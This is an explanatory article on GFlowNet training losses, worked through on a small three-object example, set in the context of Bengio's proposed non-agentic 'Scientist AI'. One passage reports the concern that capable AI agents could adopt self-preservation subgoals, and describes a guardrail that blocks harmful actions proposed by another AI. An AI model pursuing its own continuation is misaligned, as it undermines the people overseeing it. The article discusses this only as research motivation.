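# Local and whole-trajectory losses for training GFlowNet samplers

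## What a GFlowNet samples and why it is proposed for non-agentic AI

A generative flow network (GFlowNet) is a machine-learning model that builds an object, such as a molecule, a graph or a set of written statements, through a sequence of random choices. Whoever trains the model supplies a reward, a positive number R(x) for every finished object x. Training aims to make the model produce each object with probability proportional to its reward, so an object with twice the reward of another should turn up twice as often. Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues introduced the method in 2021 as a way to collect varied candidates for experiments. *GFlowNet Foundations* (Bengio, Lahlou and colleagues, 2021) then set out the general theory.

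In later work on AI safety, Yoshua Bengio, first author of *GFlowNet Foundations*, has argued since 2025 for "Scientist AI", a system meant to explain and predict without having goals of its own. He and his co-authors suggest GFlowNets as one of the methods for building it.

### The sampling problem

The target probability of an object x is R(x)/Z, where the normalizing constant Z is the sum of the rewards of all objects. Statisticians call a function like R an unnormalized probability. Computing R(x) for one object is often easy, but computing Z requires the reward of every object, and there may be far too many. For example, Jain, Deleu and colleagues (2023), in *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, cite an estimate of 10^60 feasible small molecules. A chemist can therefore know that one molecule should appear five times as often as another without knowing how often either should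 appear.

The usual way to sample without Z is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). An MCMC program starts from some object and repeatedly makes small random changes, under rules that make the visited objects match the target distribution in the long run. Jain and colleagues point out that when high-reward objects sit in small clusters, called modes, that are far apart, the time needed to sample all the modes properly can grow exponentially.

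A GFlowNet is an amortized sampler, which shifts computation from sampling to training. Once the network is trained, drawing each sample only requires running it, with no new search. Bengio and colleagues note that training would be just as intractable as MCMC if the modes shared no structure, because the modes already visited would not help predict where the others might be.

Sampling in proportion to reward also differs from maximizing reward, the usual aim of reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a high score. Jain and colleagues give a practical reason to prefer proportional sampling. In drug design, the score is typically an estimate of how strongly a molecule binds to a target protein. That estimate contains errors and omits much of what matters in a human body, such as whether the molecule also binds to other proteins and poisons the patient.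 A sampler that returns many different high-scoring molecules gives the chemist alternatives to the best-scoring one, which may be worthless.

### States, policies and flows

A GFlowNet builds objects on a directed acyclic graph, a set of points joined by arrows in which following the arrows never leads back to an earlier point. Each point is a state, which is a partly built or finished object. Each arrow is one construction step, such as adding an edge when the object is itself a graph. Every construction begins at the same start state, s0. A trajectory is a sequence of states from s0 to a finished object, and a sub-trajectory is any contiguous part of it. The GFlowNet receives a reward only when the object is complete.

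Each arrow from a state s to a next state s' has two probabilities. The forward policy P_F(s'|s) gives the probability of moving to s' from s. The sampler starts at s0 and follows P_F until an object is finished, so the probability of a trajectory is the product of its forward probabilities. The backward policy P_B(s|s') gives the probability that the last step into s' came from s. Several trajectories can end in the same object, and P_B is used to divide the object's reward among them, though the sampler does not need it to generate objects.

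The word "flow" comes from a picture of liquid poured in at s0 and dividing at every state according to the forward policy. The state flow F(s) is the amount of reward mass that passes through s. At a finished object the flow equals the reward, and at the start it equals Z. In between, two rules tie the quantities together:

- F(s) is the sum, over all next states s', of F(s') × P_B(s|s').
- P_F(s'|s) is F(s') × P_B(s|s') divided by F(s).

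Under these rules, the flow into each intermediate state equals the flow out of it. Bengio and colleagues show that this conservation, together with flow that equals the reward at each finished object, is enough for the sampler to produce objects with probability proportional to their reward.

### An example with three objects

This example uses a graph small enough to solve by hand. The sampler starts at s0 and goes to a or b. From a it goes to x or y, and from b it goes to y or z. The finished objects x, y and z have rewards 1, 2 and 5.

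Only y has more than one predecessor. A uniform backward policy splits y's reward equally, sending 1 unit back to a and 1 unit to b. State a also receives the whole reward of x, so F(a) = 1 + 1 = 2. State b also receives the whole reward of z, so F(b) = 1 + 5 = 6. The flow through the start state is the sum of these two flows, Z = 2 + 6 = 8, which equals the sum of the three rewards.

The forward policy follows by division. At the start, P_F(a|s0) = 2/8 = 1/4 and P_F(b|s0) = 6/8 = 3/4. At a the two outgoing flows are equal, so x and y each have probability 1/2. At b the flows are 1 and 5, so P_F(y|b) = 1/6 and P_F(z|b) = 5/6. Multiplying along each trajectory gives:

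| Trajectory | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| s0 → a → x | 1/4 × 1/2 | 1/8 |
| s0 → a → y | 1/4 × 1/2 | 1/8 |
| s0 → b → y | 3/4 × 1/6 | 1/8 |
| s0 → b → z | 3/4 × 5/6 | 5/8 |

Object x therefore appears with probability 1/8, y with 1/8 + 1/8 = 2/8, and z with 5/8. These probabilities equal the rewards divided by their total, 8, as required.

The division of y's reward is easy to overlook, but without it the sampler would produce y too often. If each middle state got the plain sum of the rewards within its reach, state a would get 1 + 2 = 3 and state b would get 2 + 5 = 7, for a total of 10, although the rewards add up to only 8. A sampler that chose in proportion to these numbers would produce x, y and z with probabilities 1/10, 4/10 and 5/10. Object y would appear four times as often as x instead of twice as often, only because two routes lead to it. This situation is common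 in practice, because a program can assemble the same molecule or graph in many different orders.

The equal division is only a convention. If the backward policy P_B sends all of y's reward to a, then F(a) = 3 and F(b) = 5. The sampler picks b with probability 5/8 instead of 3/4, and from b it always continues to z. From a it goes to x with probability 1/3 and to y with probability 2/3. It still produces x, y and z with probabilities 1/8, 2/8 and 5/8. So the rewards determine how often each object appears, while the flows through intermediate states also depend on P_B.

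This calculation worked backwards from the finished objects and visited all six states, which is impossible with 10^60 molecules. For problems that large, a neural network outputs the forward policy and, depending on the training method, an estimate of the state flows or of Z. Training generates trajectories, measures how far the network's outputs are from balancing along them, and adjusts the network to reduce the mismatch. Bengio and colleagues stress that the trajectories may come from a different distribution than the network's current policy, so training can explore objects that the policy would rarely reach.

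### A posterior as the reward

The problem of the unknown Z is familiar from Bayesian statistics. Bayes' rule says how probable a hypothesis θ is in the light of data D:

p(θ|D) = p(D|θ) × p(θ) / p(D)

The prior p(θ) is the probability of the hypothesis θ before seeing the data D. The likelihood p(D|θ) is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. Both may be easy to compute for any one hypothesis. But the denominator p(D) is the sum of prior times likelihood over every possible hypothesis, and for rich families of hypotheses no one can compute it.

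A GFlowNet does not need it. If the reward of a hypothesis is its prior times its likelihood, then Z is p(D), and a sampler that draws hypotheses in proportion to their reward samples from the posterior p(θ|D). In the three-object graph, let x, y and z be rival theories whose values of prior times likelihood are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 5. Only the ratio matters, because multiplying every reward by the same constant changes Z but not the probabilities. A correctly trained sampler then proposes z five times out of eight on average, and x or y the other three.

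Bengio and colleagues describe how Deleu and colleagues (2022) used a GFlowNet to sample hypotheses in the form of causal graphs (diagrams of which variables influence which) from an approximate posterior given a dataset. The method compared favourably with MCMC and with variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to the posterior.

### What Scientist AI is

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) warn that very capable AI agents could adopt subgoals such as self-preservation, because staying in operation helps with almost any goal. They propose building a system designed for understanding instead, with two components. A world model generates theories that explain the observed data, ideally each with a frequency equal to its Bayesian posterior probability. An inference machine estimates the probability of an answer Y to a question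 X, averaged over all the theories and weighted by their posterior probabilities. One intended use is as a guardrail, which estimates the probability that an action proposed by another AI would cause harm and blocks the action if that probability is too high.

Sampling in proportion to reward matters for safety because it lets a system average over theories instead of relying on one. Suppose theories x and y both imply that an action is harmful, and z implies that it is safe. A system that uses only the best theory picks z and treats the action as safe, while one that averages over the posterior puts the probability of harm at 3/8. Bengio and colleagues object to ordinary training methods because those methods allow a network to put all its probability on one explanation when others fit the data equally well.

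Exact averaging is intractable for the same reason as before, so the inference machine in the 2025 proposal is a neural network that amortizes the work. Jain and colleagues had already called GFlowNets "general purpose inference machines" two years earlier. The proposal suggests using GFlowNets to approximate the posterior over theories, to find short explanations that make an answer less uncertain, and to suggest informative experiments. GFlowNets appeal to Bengio and colleagues because a loss of exactly zero means that the network has exactly the desired probabilities, so more computing power should bring the answers closer to a known mathematical quantity. They concede that training can miss a mode altogether, and that experiments had so far covered only specialized theories, short enough for a network much smaller than the leading AI systems to generate.

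*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) has since described the design in new terms, as a Predictor and an Explainer. The Predictor takes a question about a natural-language statement in some context and estimates the statement's posterior probability. Its training data separate direct observations from claims that somebody made. Given "author A wrote that X", the system is supposed to work out how likely X is to be true, without assuming that A is right.

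The Explainer, which Bengio and colleagues call a "learned amortized proposal model", helps with that inference. Given a question, it samples a small set of latent statements, which nobody has observed directly but which could help explain the matter. If the question involves someone's claim that X, the set must include "X is true". Only the Predictor assigns probabilities to the statements, and the system can average over several sampled sets to get a better answer than the Predictor would give immediately. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a proof sketch, which, if it is good, can raise or lower confidence in a conjecture more reliably than a first impression. During training, the latent statements also help train the Predictor to judge facts that never appear in the data as observations.

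### An open choice of loss

Neither paper commits to a particular GFlowNet loss. The 2025 argument contains no equations, and its description of the inference machine mentions GFlowNet objectives only in general, alongside alternatives based on diffusion models. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues give no formula but require the training objective to be zero at the Bayesian posterior and positive everywhere else. They also require that training not depend on the consequences of releasing the system's answers. They cite work by Deleu and colleagues on causal graphs as an early implementation. A GFlowNet seems well suited to the role of the Explainer, which must sample structured sets of statements with little compute, but they specify what the Explainer should propose without choosing a loss for it.

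Anyone who builds the Explainer as a GFlowNet has to choose a training loss. The available losses differ in how much of a trajectory they check: a single step, several steps, or the whole construction from s0 to the finished object. On the three-object graph, the solution above satisfies all of them. A large network never satisfies them fully, so its behaviour depends on how well training has carried information about the reward of 5 at z back to the earlier choice between a and b. The choice of loss may also affect safety. When a sampler composes an explanation statement by statement, the early statements determine what the later ones can build on, and a whole-trajectory loss evaluates the early statements together with everything that follows from them. Does it matter, for performance or for safety, whether the loss checks one step or the whole trajectory?

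## The four balance losses defined and computed on one example

Each of the four GFlowNet losses starts from a balance condition, an equation that holds everywhere in the graph when the sampler is correct. *Rethinking GFlowNet Training* (2026) points out that this condition alone does not provide a training objective. The objective is built from the residual, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the left side to the right side. The residual is zero when the two sides are equal, negative when the left side is too small and positive when it is too large. The loss is the square of the residual, so it is never negative and is zero only when the condition holds.

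The logarithm makes the loss depend on relative error, so a flow of 1 that should be 2 produces the same loss as a flow of 1,000 that should be 2,000. In *GFlowNet Foundations*, Bengio and colleagues explain that this keeps states with large flows from influencing training much more than states with small ones. In *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) put a factor of 1/2 in front of the square, which halves every loss value but does not move the minimum. Most other papers omit this factor.

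### Flow matching and detailed balance

Bengio, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation*, turned the conservation of flow directly into a loss, flow matching. The network takes a state as input and outputs an edge flow F(s → s') for every arrow that leaves it, meaning the reward mass that passes along that arrow. The forward policy needs no separate output, because dividing each outgoing flow by their total gives its probability. The condition is that the flow into each intermediate state equals the flow out of it:

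L_FM(s) = [log (sum of flows into s / sum of flows out of s)]²

At a finished object x, the reward R(x) replaces the outgoing flow. If this loss is zero at every state except s0, flow is conserved and the flow into each finished object equals its reward, which is enough for correct sampling.

Detailed balance (DB), which *GFlowNet Foundations* introduced, checks one step at a time. The network now outputs three things: a state flow F(s), a forward policy P_F and a backward policy P_B. For a step from s to s', the condition is F(s) × P_F(s'|s) = F(s') × P_B(s|s'). Both sides estimate the flow along the same arrow, the left side from where the arrow starts and the right side from where it ends. The loss is:

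L_DB(s → s') = [log (F(s) × P_F(s'|s) / (F(s') × P_B(s|s')))]²

If s' is a finished object, R(s') replaces F(s').

Zero DB loss on every step also guarantees correct sampling, because it implies flow matching at every state. Summing the DB condition over all predecessors of a state s' gives the total flow into s' on the left side and F(s') on the right, since the backward probabilities add up to 1. Summing over the next states of s' shows in the same way that the flow out of s' is also F(s'), so the flows in and out are equal.

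### Trajectory balance

Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, proposed a loss that needs no state flows except the one at the start. The network outputs P_F and P_B, and training also adjusts a single number Z, the estimate of the normalizing constant. For a complete trajectory τ that ends in x, let P_F(τ) be the product of the forward probabilities along it, and P_B(τ|x) the product of the backward probabilities from x to s0. The condition for trajectory balance (TB) is Z × P_F(τ) = R(x) × P_B(τ|x), and the loss is:

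L_TB(τ) = [log (Z × P_F(τ) / (R(x) × P_B(τ|x)))]²

Whitammer and colleagues prove that a loss of zero on all complete trajectories makes the sampler correct. Pick an object x and add up the condition over every trajectory that ends in x. The left side becomes Z times the probability that the sampler produces x, since the sampler can only reach x along one of these trajectories. On the right, the backward probabilities add up to 1, because anyone who walks backwards from x must arrive at s0 along exactly one of them. What remains is

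Z × (probability of x) = R(x)

This holds for every x with the same Z, so probabilities are proportional to rewards. Summing over all objects shows that Z must equal the total reward. In the solved three-object graph, the two trajectories that end in y have probability 1/8 each, and 8 × (1/8 + 1/8) gives y's reward of 2.

The loss must be zero on all trajectories because of the sum. Zero loss on only one trajectory guarantees nothing about the sampler, as the example will show.

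### Sub-trajectory balance

*Learning GFlowNets From Partial Episodes For Improved Convergence And Stability* (Madan, Rector-Brooks and colleagues, 2023) defines a loss on sub-trajectories of any length. The network has the same outputs as for DB. For a sub-trajectory from s_i to s_j, the state flow at s_i times the product of the forward probabilities should equal the state flow at s_j times the product of the backward probabilities. As before, the loss is the squared logarithm of the ratio of the two sides, and R(x) replaces the flow at a finished object.

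A trajectory of n steps contains n(n + 1)/2 such stretches. Sub-trajectory balance, or SubTB(λ), takes a weighted average of all their losses, where a stretch of k steps has weight λ^k:

SubTB(λ) = sum of (λ^k × loss of each stretch) / sum of (λ^k)

The experimenter chooses the positive number λ. With λ = 1 every stretch has the same weight, smaller values give more weight to short stretches, and larger values give more weight to long ones. If the loss is zero for every stretch in the graph, the DB condition holds on every step and the TB condition holds on every complete trajectory. Either condition alone is enough for correct sampling.

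| Loss | What one term compares | What training adjusts |
|---|---|---|
| Flow matching | Flow into and out of one state | Edge flows |
| DB | The two ends of one step | F(s), P_F, P_B |
| SubTB(λ) | The two ends of a stretch | F(s), P_F, P_B |
| TB | The start and the finished object | Z, P_F, P_B |

### The losses on an untrained sampler

This example again uses the three-object graph, where x, y and z have rewards of 1, 2 and 5, before any training. Every forward choice has probability 1/2, and all state flows and Z equal 1. The sampled path goes from s0 to b to z. Both backward probabilities on this path are 1 because b and z have only one predecessor each.

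| Check | Left side | Right side | Residual | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DB on s0 → b | 1 × 1/2 | 1 × 1 | −0.693 | 0.480 |
| DB on b → z | 1 × 1/2 | 5 × 1 | −2.303 | 5.302 |
| TB on s0 → b → z | 1 × 1/2 × 1/2 | 5 × 1 × 1 | −2.996 | 8.974 |

The path's three subtrajectories are its two steps and the whole trajectory. With λ = 1, the SubTB loss is the unweighted average of their losses, (0.480 + 5.302 + 8.974)/3 = 4.919.

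For flow matching, giving every arrow a flow of 1/2 produces the same forward choices. State b then receives 1/2 and sends out 1, and z receives 1/2 but has a reward of 5. The residuals are again −0.693 and −2.303, matching those of DB because b and z have one predecessor each. Whitammer and colleagues note that DB reduces to flow matching in any graph where every state has one predecessor. The two losses differ in form at y, where flow matching adds the flows from a and b and compares the total with 2, while DB checks each of the two arrows separately.

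All the residuals in the table are negative, partly because Z and the state flows start far too low. If Z had its correct value of 8, the TB residual would be log(8 × 1/4 / 5) = −0.916 for the path to z and +0.693 for each of the other three trajectories. With the correct Z, a TB residual is the logarithm of a trajectory's actual probability divided by the probability it should have under P_B. The untrained sampler takes each trajectory with probability 1/4, which is too low for the path to z, which should have 5/8, and too high for the others, which should have 1/8 each.

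A wrong Z can also hide an error. With Z = 20, the left side of the condition for the path to z is 20 × 1/4 = 5, so the TB loss on this path is zero even though the forward probabilities have not changed. The error is still visible on the other three trajectories, which now each have a residual of log 5 = 1.609.

### How the losses form one family

The TB residual in the table is the sum of the two DB residuals: −0.693 − 2.303 = −2.996. This is true of any trajectory in any graph. Adding logarithms means multiplying the ratios inside them, and here the product is

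[F(s0) × P_F(b|s0) / (F(b) × P_B(s0|b))] × [F(b) × P_F(z|b) / (R(z) × P_B(b|z))]

F(b) appears once in the denominator and once in the numerator, so it cancels. On a longer trajectory every intermediate state flow cancels, and the only flows left are F(s0), which is Z, and the final reward. On part of a trajectory, the same cancellation leaves only the flows at its two ends. So if DB holds on every step, sub-trajectory balance holds on every part of the trajectory.

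F(b) cancels when the DB residuals are added, so raising it from 1 to 2 changes the residuals to −1.386 and −1.609 but leaves their sum at −2.996. The average DB loss drops from 2.891 to about 2.256, although the sampler still makes the same choices. The TB loss stays at 8.974 because it doesn't include F(b).

Conversely, the DB loss can be positive even when the sampler is correct. Suppose the forward policy is correct, with probability 3/4 for b and then 5/6 for z, and Z is 8, but F(b) is still 1 instead of 6. The DB residuals are log 6 = 1.792 and log(1/6) = −1.792, which sum to zero, so the TB loss is zero. Yet each step has a DB loss of 3.210, because the network has not learned how much reward mass passes through b. A zero DB loss requires a correct flow at every state as well as a correct sampler.

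The DB residuals sum to the TB residual, but the DB losses do not sum to the TB loss, because TB squares the sum and DB squares each residual separately. For the untrained path, the DB losses total 5.782, and the TB loss is larger by 2 × 0.693 × 2.303 = 3.192. This product combines the residuals of both steps in one term, whereas DB links the steps only through F(b), which appears in both checks. This difference affects how quickly the first choice responds to a reward at the end.

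SubTB(λ) covers the range between the two. On the path to z, each single step has weight λ and the whole trajectory has weight λ². Dividing through by λ gives

SubTB(λ) = (5.782 + 8.974 × λ) / (2 + λ)

| λ | Loss on s0 → b → z |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 2.891 (the average DB loss) |
| 0.9 | 4.779 |
| 1 | 4.919 |
| 10 | 7.961 |
| Towards infinity | 8.974 (the TB loss) |

When λ is tiny, λ² is negligible next to λ, so only the single steps count, while a huge λ makes the longest stretch outweigh all the others. Madan and colleagues used λ = 0.9 in their main experiments on grids. *gfnx* (2025), which presents a software library for GFlowNets, lists DB, TB and SubTB as the main existing objectives and treats DB and TB as special cases of SubTB.

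Whitammer and colleagues suggest dividing a trajectory at selected states, called hubs, estimating state flows only there and checking the stretches between them. DB treats every state as a hub, while TB treats only s0 as one. *Learning Shortest Paths with Generative Flow Networks* (2026) sums TB losses over all prefixes of a trajectory, the stretches that begin at s0, to get more information from each sampled path.

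Whitammer and colleagues derive a condition that does not require Z. It applies to a path that goes backwards from one finished object and then forwards to another. In the solved graph, going from z back to b and forward to y gives R(z) × P_B(b|z) × P_F(y|b) = 5 × 1 × 1/6 = 5/6. The opposite direction gives R(y) × P_B(b|y) × P_F(z|b) = 2 × 1/2 × 5/6, which is also 5/6. Neither side contains a flow. The causal-graph sampler of Deleu and colleagues used a special case of this condition, and the loss for sequences that can stop at any point is related to it.

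### The training loop and the cost of an update

Whitammer and colleagues give a short training procedure for TB, which works for the other losses with a different formula in the third step:

1. Start at s0 and follow the forward policy, or a more random version of it, to a finished object x.
2. Compute the reward R(x).
3. Run the network on the states along the trajectory and compute the loss.
4. Adjust the network's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then return to the first step.

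For DB, the third step adds up the losses of all the steps in the trajectory, so DB, too, normally trains on complete trajectories from s0 to a finished object. It is local because each term compares only the two ends of one step.

Training is on-policy if the trajectories are sampled from the current forward policy, and off-policy if they come from any other training distribution. Madan and colleagues, for example, choose the next state uniformly at random with a small probability. The guarantees require the training distribution to give every trajectory (or every step or state, for the local losses) a positive probability, since an error on a trajectory that is never sampled adds nothing to the loss. Beyond that, the choice is practical. Bengio and colleagues warn that uniform sampling would be very wasteful, and that the current policy alone may miss whole modes. According to *Rethinking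 GFlowNet Training*, practitioners usually let the training distribution change with the policy, so the loss is an average over a changing set of trajectories.

Z needs care in TB because it enters the loss of every trajectory. Whitammer and colleagues train log Z instead of Z, which turns the formula's products into sums. They also give log Z a higher learning rate than the policies, using 0.1 for log Z and 0.001 for the network in their grid experiments. With plain gradient steps, log Z is then a weighted moving average of the values that would have balanced recent trajectories.

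The amount of computation in an update depends mainly on how many states the network has to process. Flow matching takes the most because the network outputs only the flows that leave a state, while the loss also uses the flows that enter it, so the network must run on every predecessor. In the small graph, a trajectory that reaches y through b still requires a run on a. In a graph of molecules, a state can have many predecessors, and the program must first work out what they are. DB and TB need only one evaluation of the two policies for each state on the trajectory.

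Whitammer and colleagues measured the difference on a task in which the sampler assembles molecules from building blocks in at most eight steps. TB ran up to five times as fast as flow matching. They attribute most of the gain to how the two losses handle predecessors, but part of it came from other factors, such as how early a trained model tends to finish a molecule. The gain also appeared smaller on newer hardware than on the older graphics processor they used.

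Madan and colleagues conclude that a SubTB update takes little more computation than a DB or TB update, even though the number of stretches grows with the square of the trajectory's length. In one of their tasks, the sampler generates strings of 120 bits, and if it adds one bit at a time, each string has 120 × 121/2 = 7,260 stretches. All of these stretches reuse the same state flows and step probabilities, which are computed in one forward pass through the network. One backward pass computes the gradient. Only the adding and subtracting of logarithms grows quadratically, and this takes little computation compared with running a deep network.

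### Fixed and learned backward policies

All four losses train the sampler to match the rewards, but the rewards alone do not determine the forward policy. In the small graph, if the backward policy sends a share q of y's reward to a, then F(a) = 1 + 2q and F(b) = 7 − 2q. The correct probability of going to b first is then (7 − 2q)/8, which falls from 7/8 when q = 0 to 5/8 when q = 1.

Once P_B and R are both fixed, however, only one forward policy is correct. Bengio and colleagues prove this for any graph, and the calculation above shows the argument on one example. The rewards fix the flow at every finished object, P_B divides each flow among the predecessors, and this continues back to s0 until every arrow has a definite flow. P_F then follows by division. (At a state with no flow, P_F can be anything, because the sampler never gets there.) DB, SubTB and TB therefore have the same target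 forward policy when they use the same fixed P_B. They differ in how training approaches that policy and in what errors remain when training stops. Flow matching has no separate P_B to fix, since the edge flows already imply one.

*Evaluating GFlowNet from partial episodes for stable and flexible policy-based training* (2026) notes that P_B can be chosen freely at the intermediate arrows. It is usually either set to uniform over the predecessors or trained together with P_F on the same loss. Hu and colleagues also mention recent methods that train P_B separately, using its own criterion.

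A learned P_B cannot always satisfy DB by choosing the backward probability that balances each step, because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, the backward probabilities into each state must add up to 1. At z, where b is the only predecessor, P_B has to be 1, so the network cannot adjust it to correct an imbalance. At y, the network can shift probability between a and b, but it can balance both arrows only if the flows arriving from them add up to 2.

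Learning P_B allows more correct solutions, which can speed up training. Whitammer and colleagues tested both options on a 64 × 64 grid, where each step moves one cell along one of the two axes or ends the trajectory. Models with a learned P_B converged much faster than models with a uniform one, and tended to take all their steps along one axis before moving along the other. Whitammer and colleagues suggest that such a policy is easier for a network to represent, because over much of the grid it needs only a constant choice between continuing and stopping. With a uniform P_B, the unique correct policy has probabilities that vary from cell to cell. For molecules, they used a uniform P_B because it is hard to build a network that assigns consistent probabilities to predecessors when the same molecule can have several representations.

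Some problems allow only one backward policy. For example, a sampler that writes a sequence from left to right can reach each partial sequence only by adding the last symbol to the sequence before it. Every backward probability is therefore 1, the TB condition becomes Z × P_F(τ) = R(x), and the rewards alone determine the correct forward policy.

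## How a reward at the end reaches the first decisions

A GFlowNet receives a reward only for a finished object, but its first choices determine which objects it can still finish. In the three-object graph, once a sampler moves to state a, it can no longer produce z, the object with the highest reward. Training must therefore pass information about the final reward back to the choices that led to it, which is called credit assignment. Whitammer and colleagues designed TB because they found that flow matching and DB do this inefficiently when sequences are long.

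### The first update in the example

Before training, every forward choice in the example has probability 1/2, and Z and all state flows equal 1. Suppose again that the first sampled path goes from s0 to b to z. Each check that includes the first choice is the square of a residual that contains log P_F(b|s0) once, so its gradient with respect to that log-probability is twice the residual. If the gradient is negative, training raises the probability of choosing b, because doing so lowers the loss.

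Under TB the gradient is 2 × (−2.996), or about −5.99. The TB residual contains log R(z), so the reward affects the first choice immediately. Under DB, only the check on s0 → b contains the first choice, and its gradient is 2 × (−0.693), or about −1.39. That check compares F(s0) with F(b), and neither flow depends on the reward yet. Raising the reward of z from 5 to 500 makes the difference plain:

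| Loss | Gradient if R(z) = 5 | Gradient if R(z) = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| TB | −5.99 | −15.20 |
| SubTB with λ = 1 | −2.46 | −5.53 |
| DB | −1.39 | −1.39 |

These numbers would apply if training could change log P_F(b|s0) alone. But a real network outputs a score for each option, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so b can gain only what a loses. The update therefore depends on the difference between the pushes towards a and towards b, averaged over the four equally likely paths. Under DB, the checks on s0 → a and s0 → b both have a residual of −0.693, so the two pushes cancel and b still has probability 1/2 after the first update. Under TB, the three paths to x and y have a residual of −1.386 each and the path to z has −2.996, so the average update moves probability from a to b.

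DB needs a second update to do the same. In the first update, the reward changes F(b), which appears in both checks on the path to z. The check on b → z pushes log F(b) up with a strength of 4.61, and the check on s0 → b pushes it down with a strength of 1.39. On the other three paths, the pushes on the middle state cancel, so F(b) rises while F(a) stays at 1. In the second update, the residual on s0 → b is more negative than the one on s0 → a, so the sampler becomes more likely to choose b than a.

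### How the delay grows with length

Suppose a trajectory has n steps and a table stores a separate number for every flow and every choice, so changing one entry doesn't change the others. If each training pass applies all the DB checks at the same time, the reward changes the last intermediate flow in the first pass, the flow before it in the second, and so on, until it reaches the first choice in pass n. With TB, the reward reaches the first choice in one pass, whatever the trajectory's length. For the 120-bit strings built one bit at a time, DB needs 120 passes and TB needs one.

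Even then, only a small part of the reward's effect reaches the first decision in pass n. With a learning rate of 0.1, a change in one log-flow shifts the one before it by a fifth of that change in the next pass. Over ten steps, the first shift to arrive is 0.2^10 of the original change, about one ten-millionth, and the rest builds up over later passes. Under TB, a fifth of the change reaches the first choice immediately. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in *GFlowNet Foundations* that flow matching and DB take many updates and many sampled trajectories to carry a mismatch at the end back to earlier steps.

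They also looked for a more direct method, based on how balanced flows depend on each other. In the solved example, half of the flow into y comes from a, so raising F(a) by 1% should raise F(y) by 0.5%. Chaining these relations along a trajectory gives an estimate of how an early change affects the end. But the relations hold only when the flows already balance, so the estimate is biased during training, when it would be most useful.

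A drawback of TB is that it pushes every choice on a trajectory with the same strength, here 5.99 for both the step to b and the step to z, whether or not that choice made a difference. Only comparing many trajectories shows which choices mattered, so the gradient is noisier.

With SubTB(λ), the delay depends on λ. In the 120-step task with λ = 0.9, the stretch covering the whole trajectory has 0.9^119 times the weight of a single step, or less than four millionths, so the reward has almost no direct effect on the first choice. But a ten-step stretch still has 39% of the weight of a single step, so information about the reward can move back about ten steps per pass instead of one.

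### What shortens the delay for local losses

The count of n passes applies when a program runs all the DB checks at once. If it instead runs them one after another, starting from the last step, the reward can reach the first step in one sweep, though that sweep takes n separate updates instead of one combined update. In the example with a learning rate of 0.1, the check on b → z first raises log F(b) by 0.46. The residual on s0 → b then becomes −1.154, and the gradient for the first choice is −2.31 instead of −1.39.

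Some training programs get part of this benefit by choosing which steps to train on. In *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL*, Tiapkin, Morozov and colleagues (2023) stored past steps in a replay buffer for reuse and drew those with large recent errors more often. In an untrained network, the large errors tend to be at the end, where the reward enters. On the bit-string task, they also found that multiplying the loss on final steps by a factor such as 2 or 5 helped.

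Neural networks also differ from tables because the same parameters produce the flows and choices of all states. An update at the end of a trajectory also changes the outputs at the start, so the reward can influence the first choice long before pass n. How useful this is depends on how well the network generalizes. If the network represents a and b similarly, an update that raises F(b) may also raise F(a), which doesn't help the sampler choose between them.

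Early states also get far more training than late ones, since every trajectory passes through s0 while few pass through any particular late state. This helps under DB because a state flow retains information from earlier trajectories. Suppose that Z and F(b) are already correct, at 8 and 6, but every choice still has probability 1/2. The next trajectory goes through b and ends at y. The DB residual on s0 → b is log(8 × 1/2 / 6) = −0.405, so the update correctly makes b more likely. The TB residual on the same trajectory is +0.693, so TB makes b less likely, and corrects this only when other trajectories reach z. A local loss can be slow to learn about the rewards beyond b, but once F(b) is accurate, every visit to b provides that information.

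### Training both flows or holding one fixed

Standard DB training adjusts the flows at both ends of a step. The residual contains log F(s) with a plus sign and log F(s') with a minus sign, so the gradient pushes the two flows in opposite directions. If s' is closer to the reward, its flow is often the better estimate, but a mismatch changes it just as much as the flow at s.

The effect is visible in the first update of the example. The correct value of F(a) is 2, and the checks on a → x and a → y both push it up from 1. But the check on s0 → a compares F(a) with F(s0) × 1/2 = 1/2 and pushes it down by as much as those two combined push it up, so F(a) stays at 1. At b, the same kind of downward push cancels 30% of the upward push from z. The estimate at s0 contains no information about any reward, yet it delays the correction of later flows that do contain such information.

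The alternative is to hold F(s') fixed while computing the gradient, so that only F(s) and P_F move to match it. In the example, F(a) and F(b) would both rise in the first update, and the push on log F(b) along the path to z would be the full 4.61. Zero loss on every step still requires the same balance, so the correct solution does not change. If each pass could also solve its checks exactly against the fixed values, n passes would complete the calculation, as in the hand solution that worked backwards from the finished objects.

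In practice, a second copy of the network, called a target network, supplies the fixed values. Tiapkin and colleagues updated this copy gradually toward the trained network on the grid and molecule tasks, and replaced it with a fresh copy every five iterations on bit strings. Updating the target network more slowly gives steadier targets but adds delay, because information about the reward must reach the target network before it can move back another step.

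On grids with a uniform P_B, a method of this kind converged faster than DB. The fixed target may not be the only cause, because the method also used a replay buffer and limited the influence of very large errors. Tiapkin and colleagues tested a simpler version without these two additions. It converged faster than the fuller versions on two-dimensional grids and more slowly on four-dimensional ones, so the additions cannot explain the whole advantage. But even the simpler version differs from ordinary DB in more than the fixed target, because its network outputs edge flows instead of separate state flows and policies.

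### The same losses in reinforcement learning

Researchers in reinforcement learning have studied slow credit assignment for decades. A temporal-difference algorithm corrects its estimate of future reward at one state using its estimate at a later one, while a Monte Carlo algorithm waits for the outcome of the whole sequence before correcting its estimate. *Distributional GFlowNets with Quantile Flows* (2023) puts TB in the Monte Carlo group and flow matching, DB and sub-trajectory balance in the temporal-difference group.

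In maximum-entropy (or soft) reinforcement learning, a policy earns a bonus for randomness in addition to its reward. If the final reward is log R(x) and each object has only one construction path, the best such policy samples objects in proportion to R(x). If objects have several paths, it samples them in proportion to R(x) times their number of paths, so objects with more paths appear too often. *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments* (Deleu, Nouri and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this bias with a graph of the same shape as the three-object graph.

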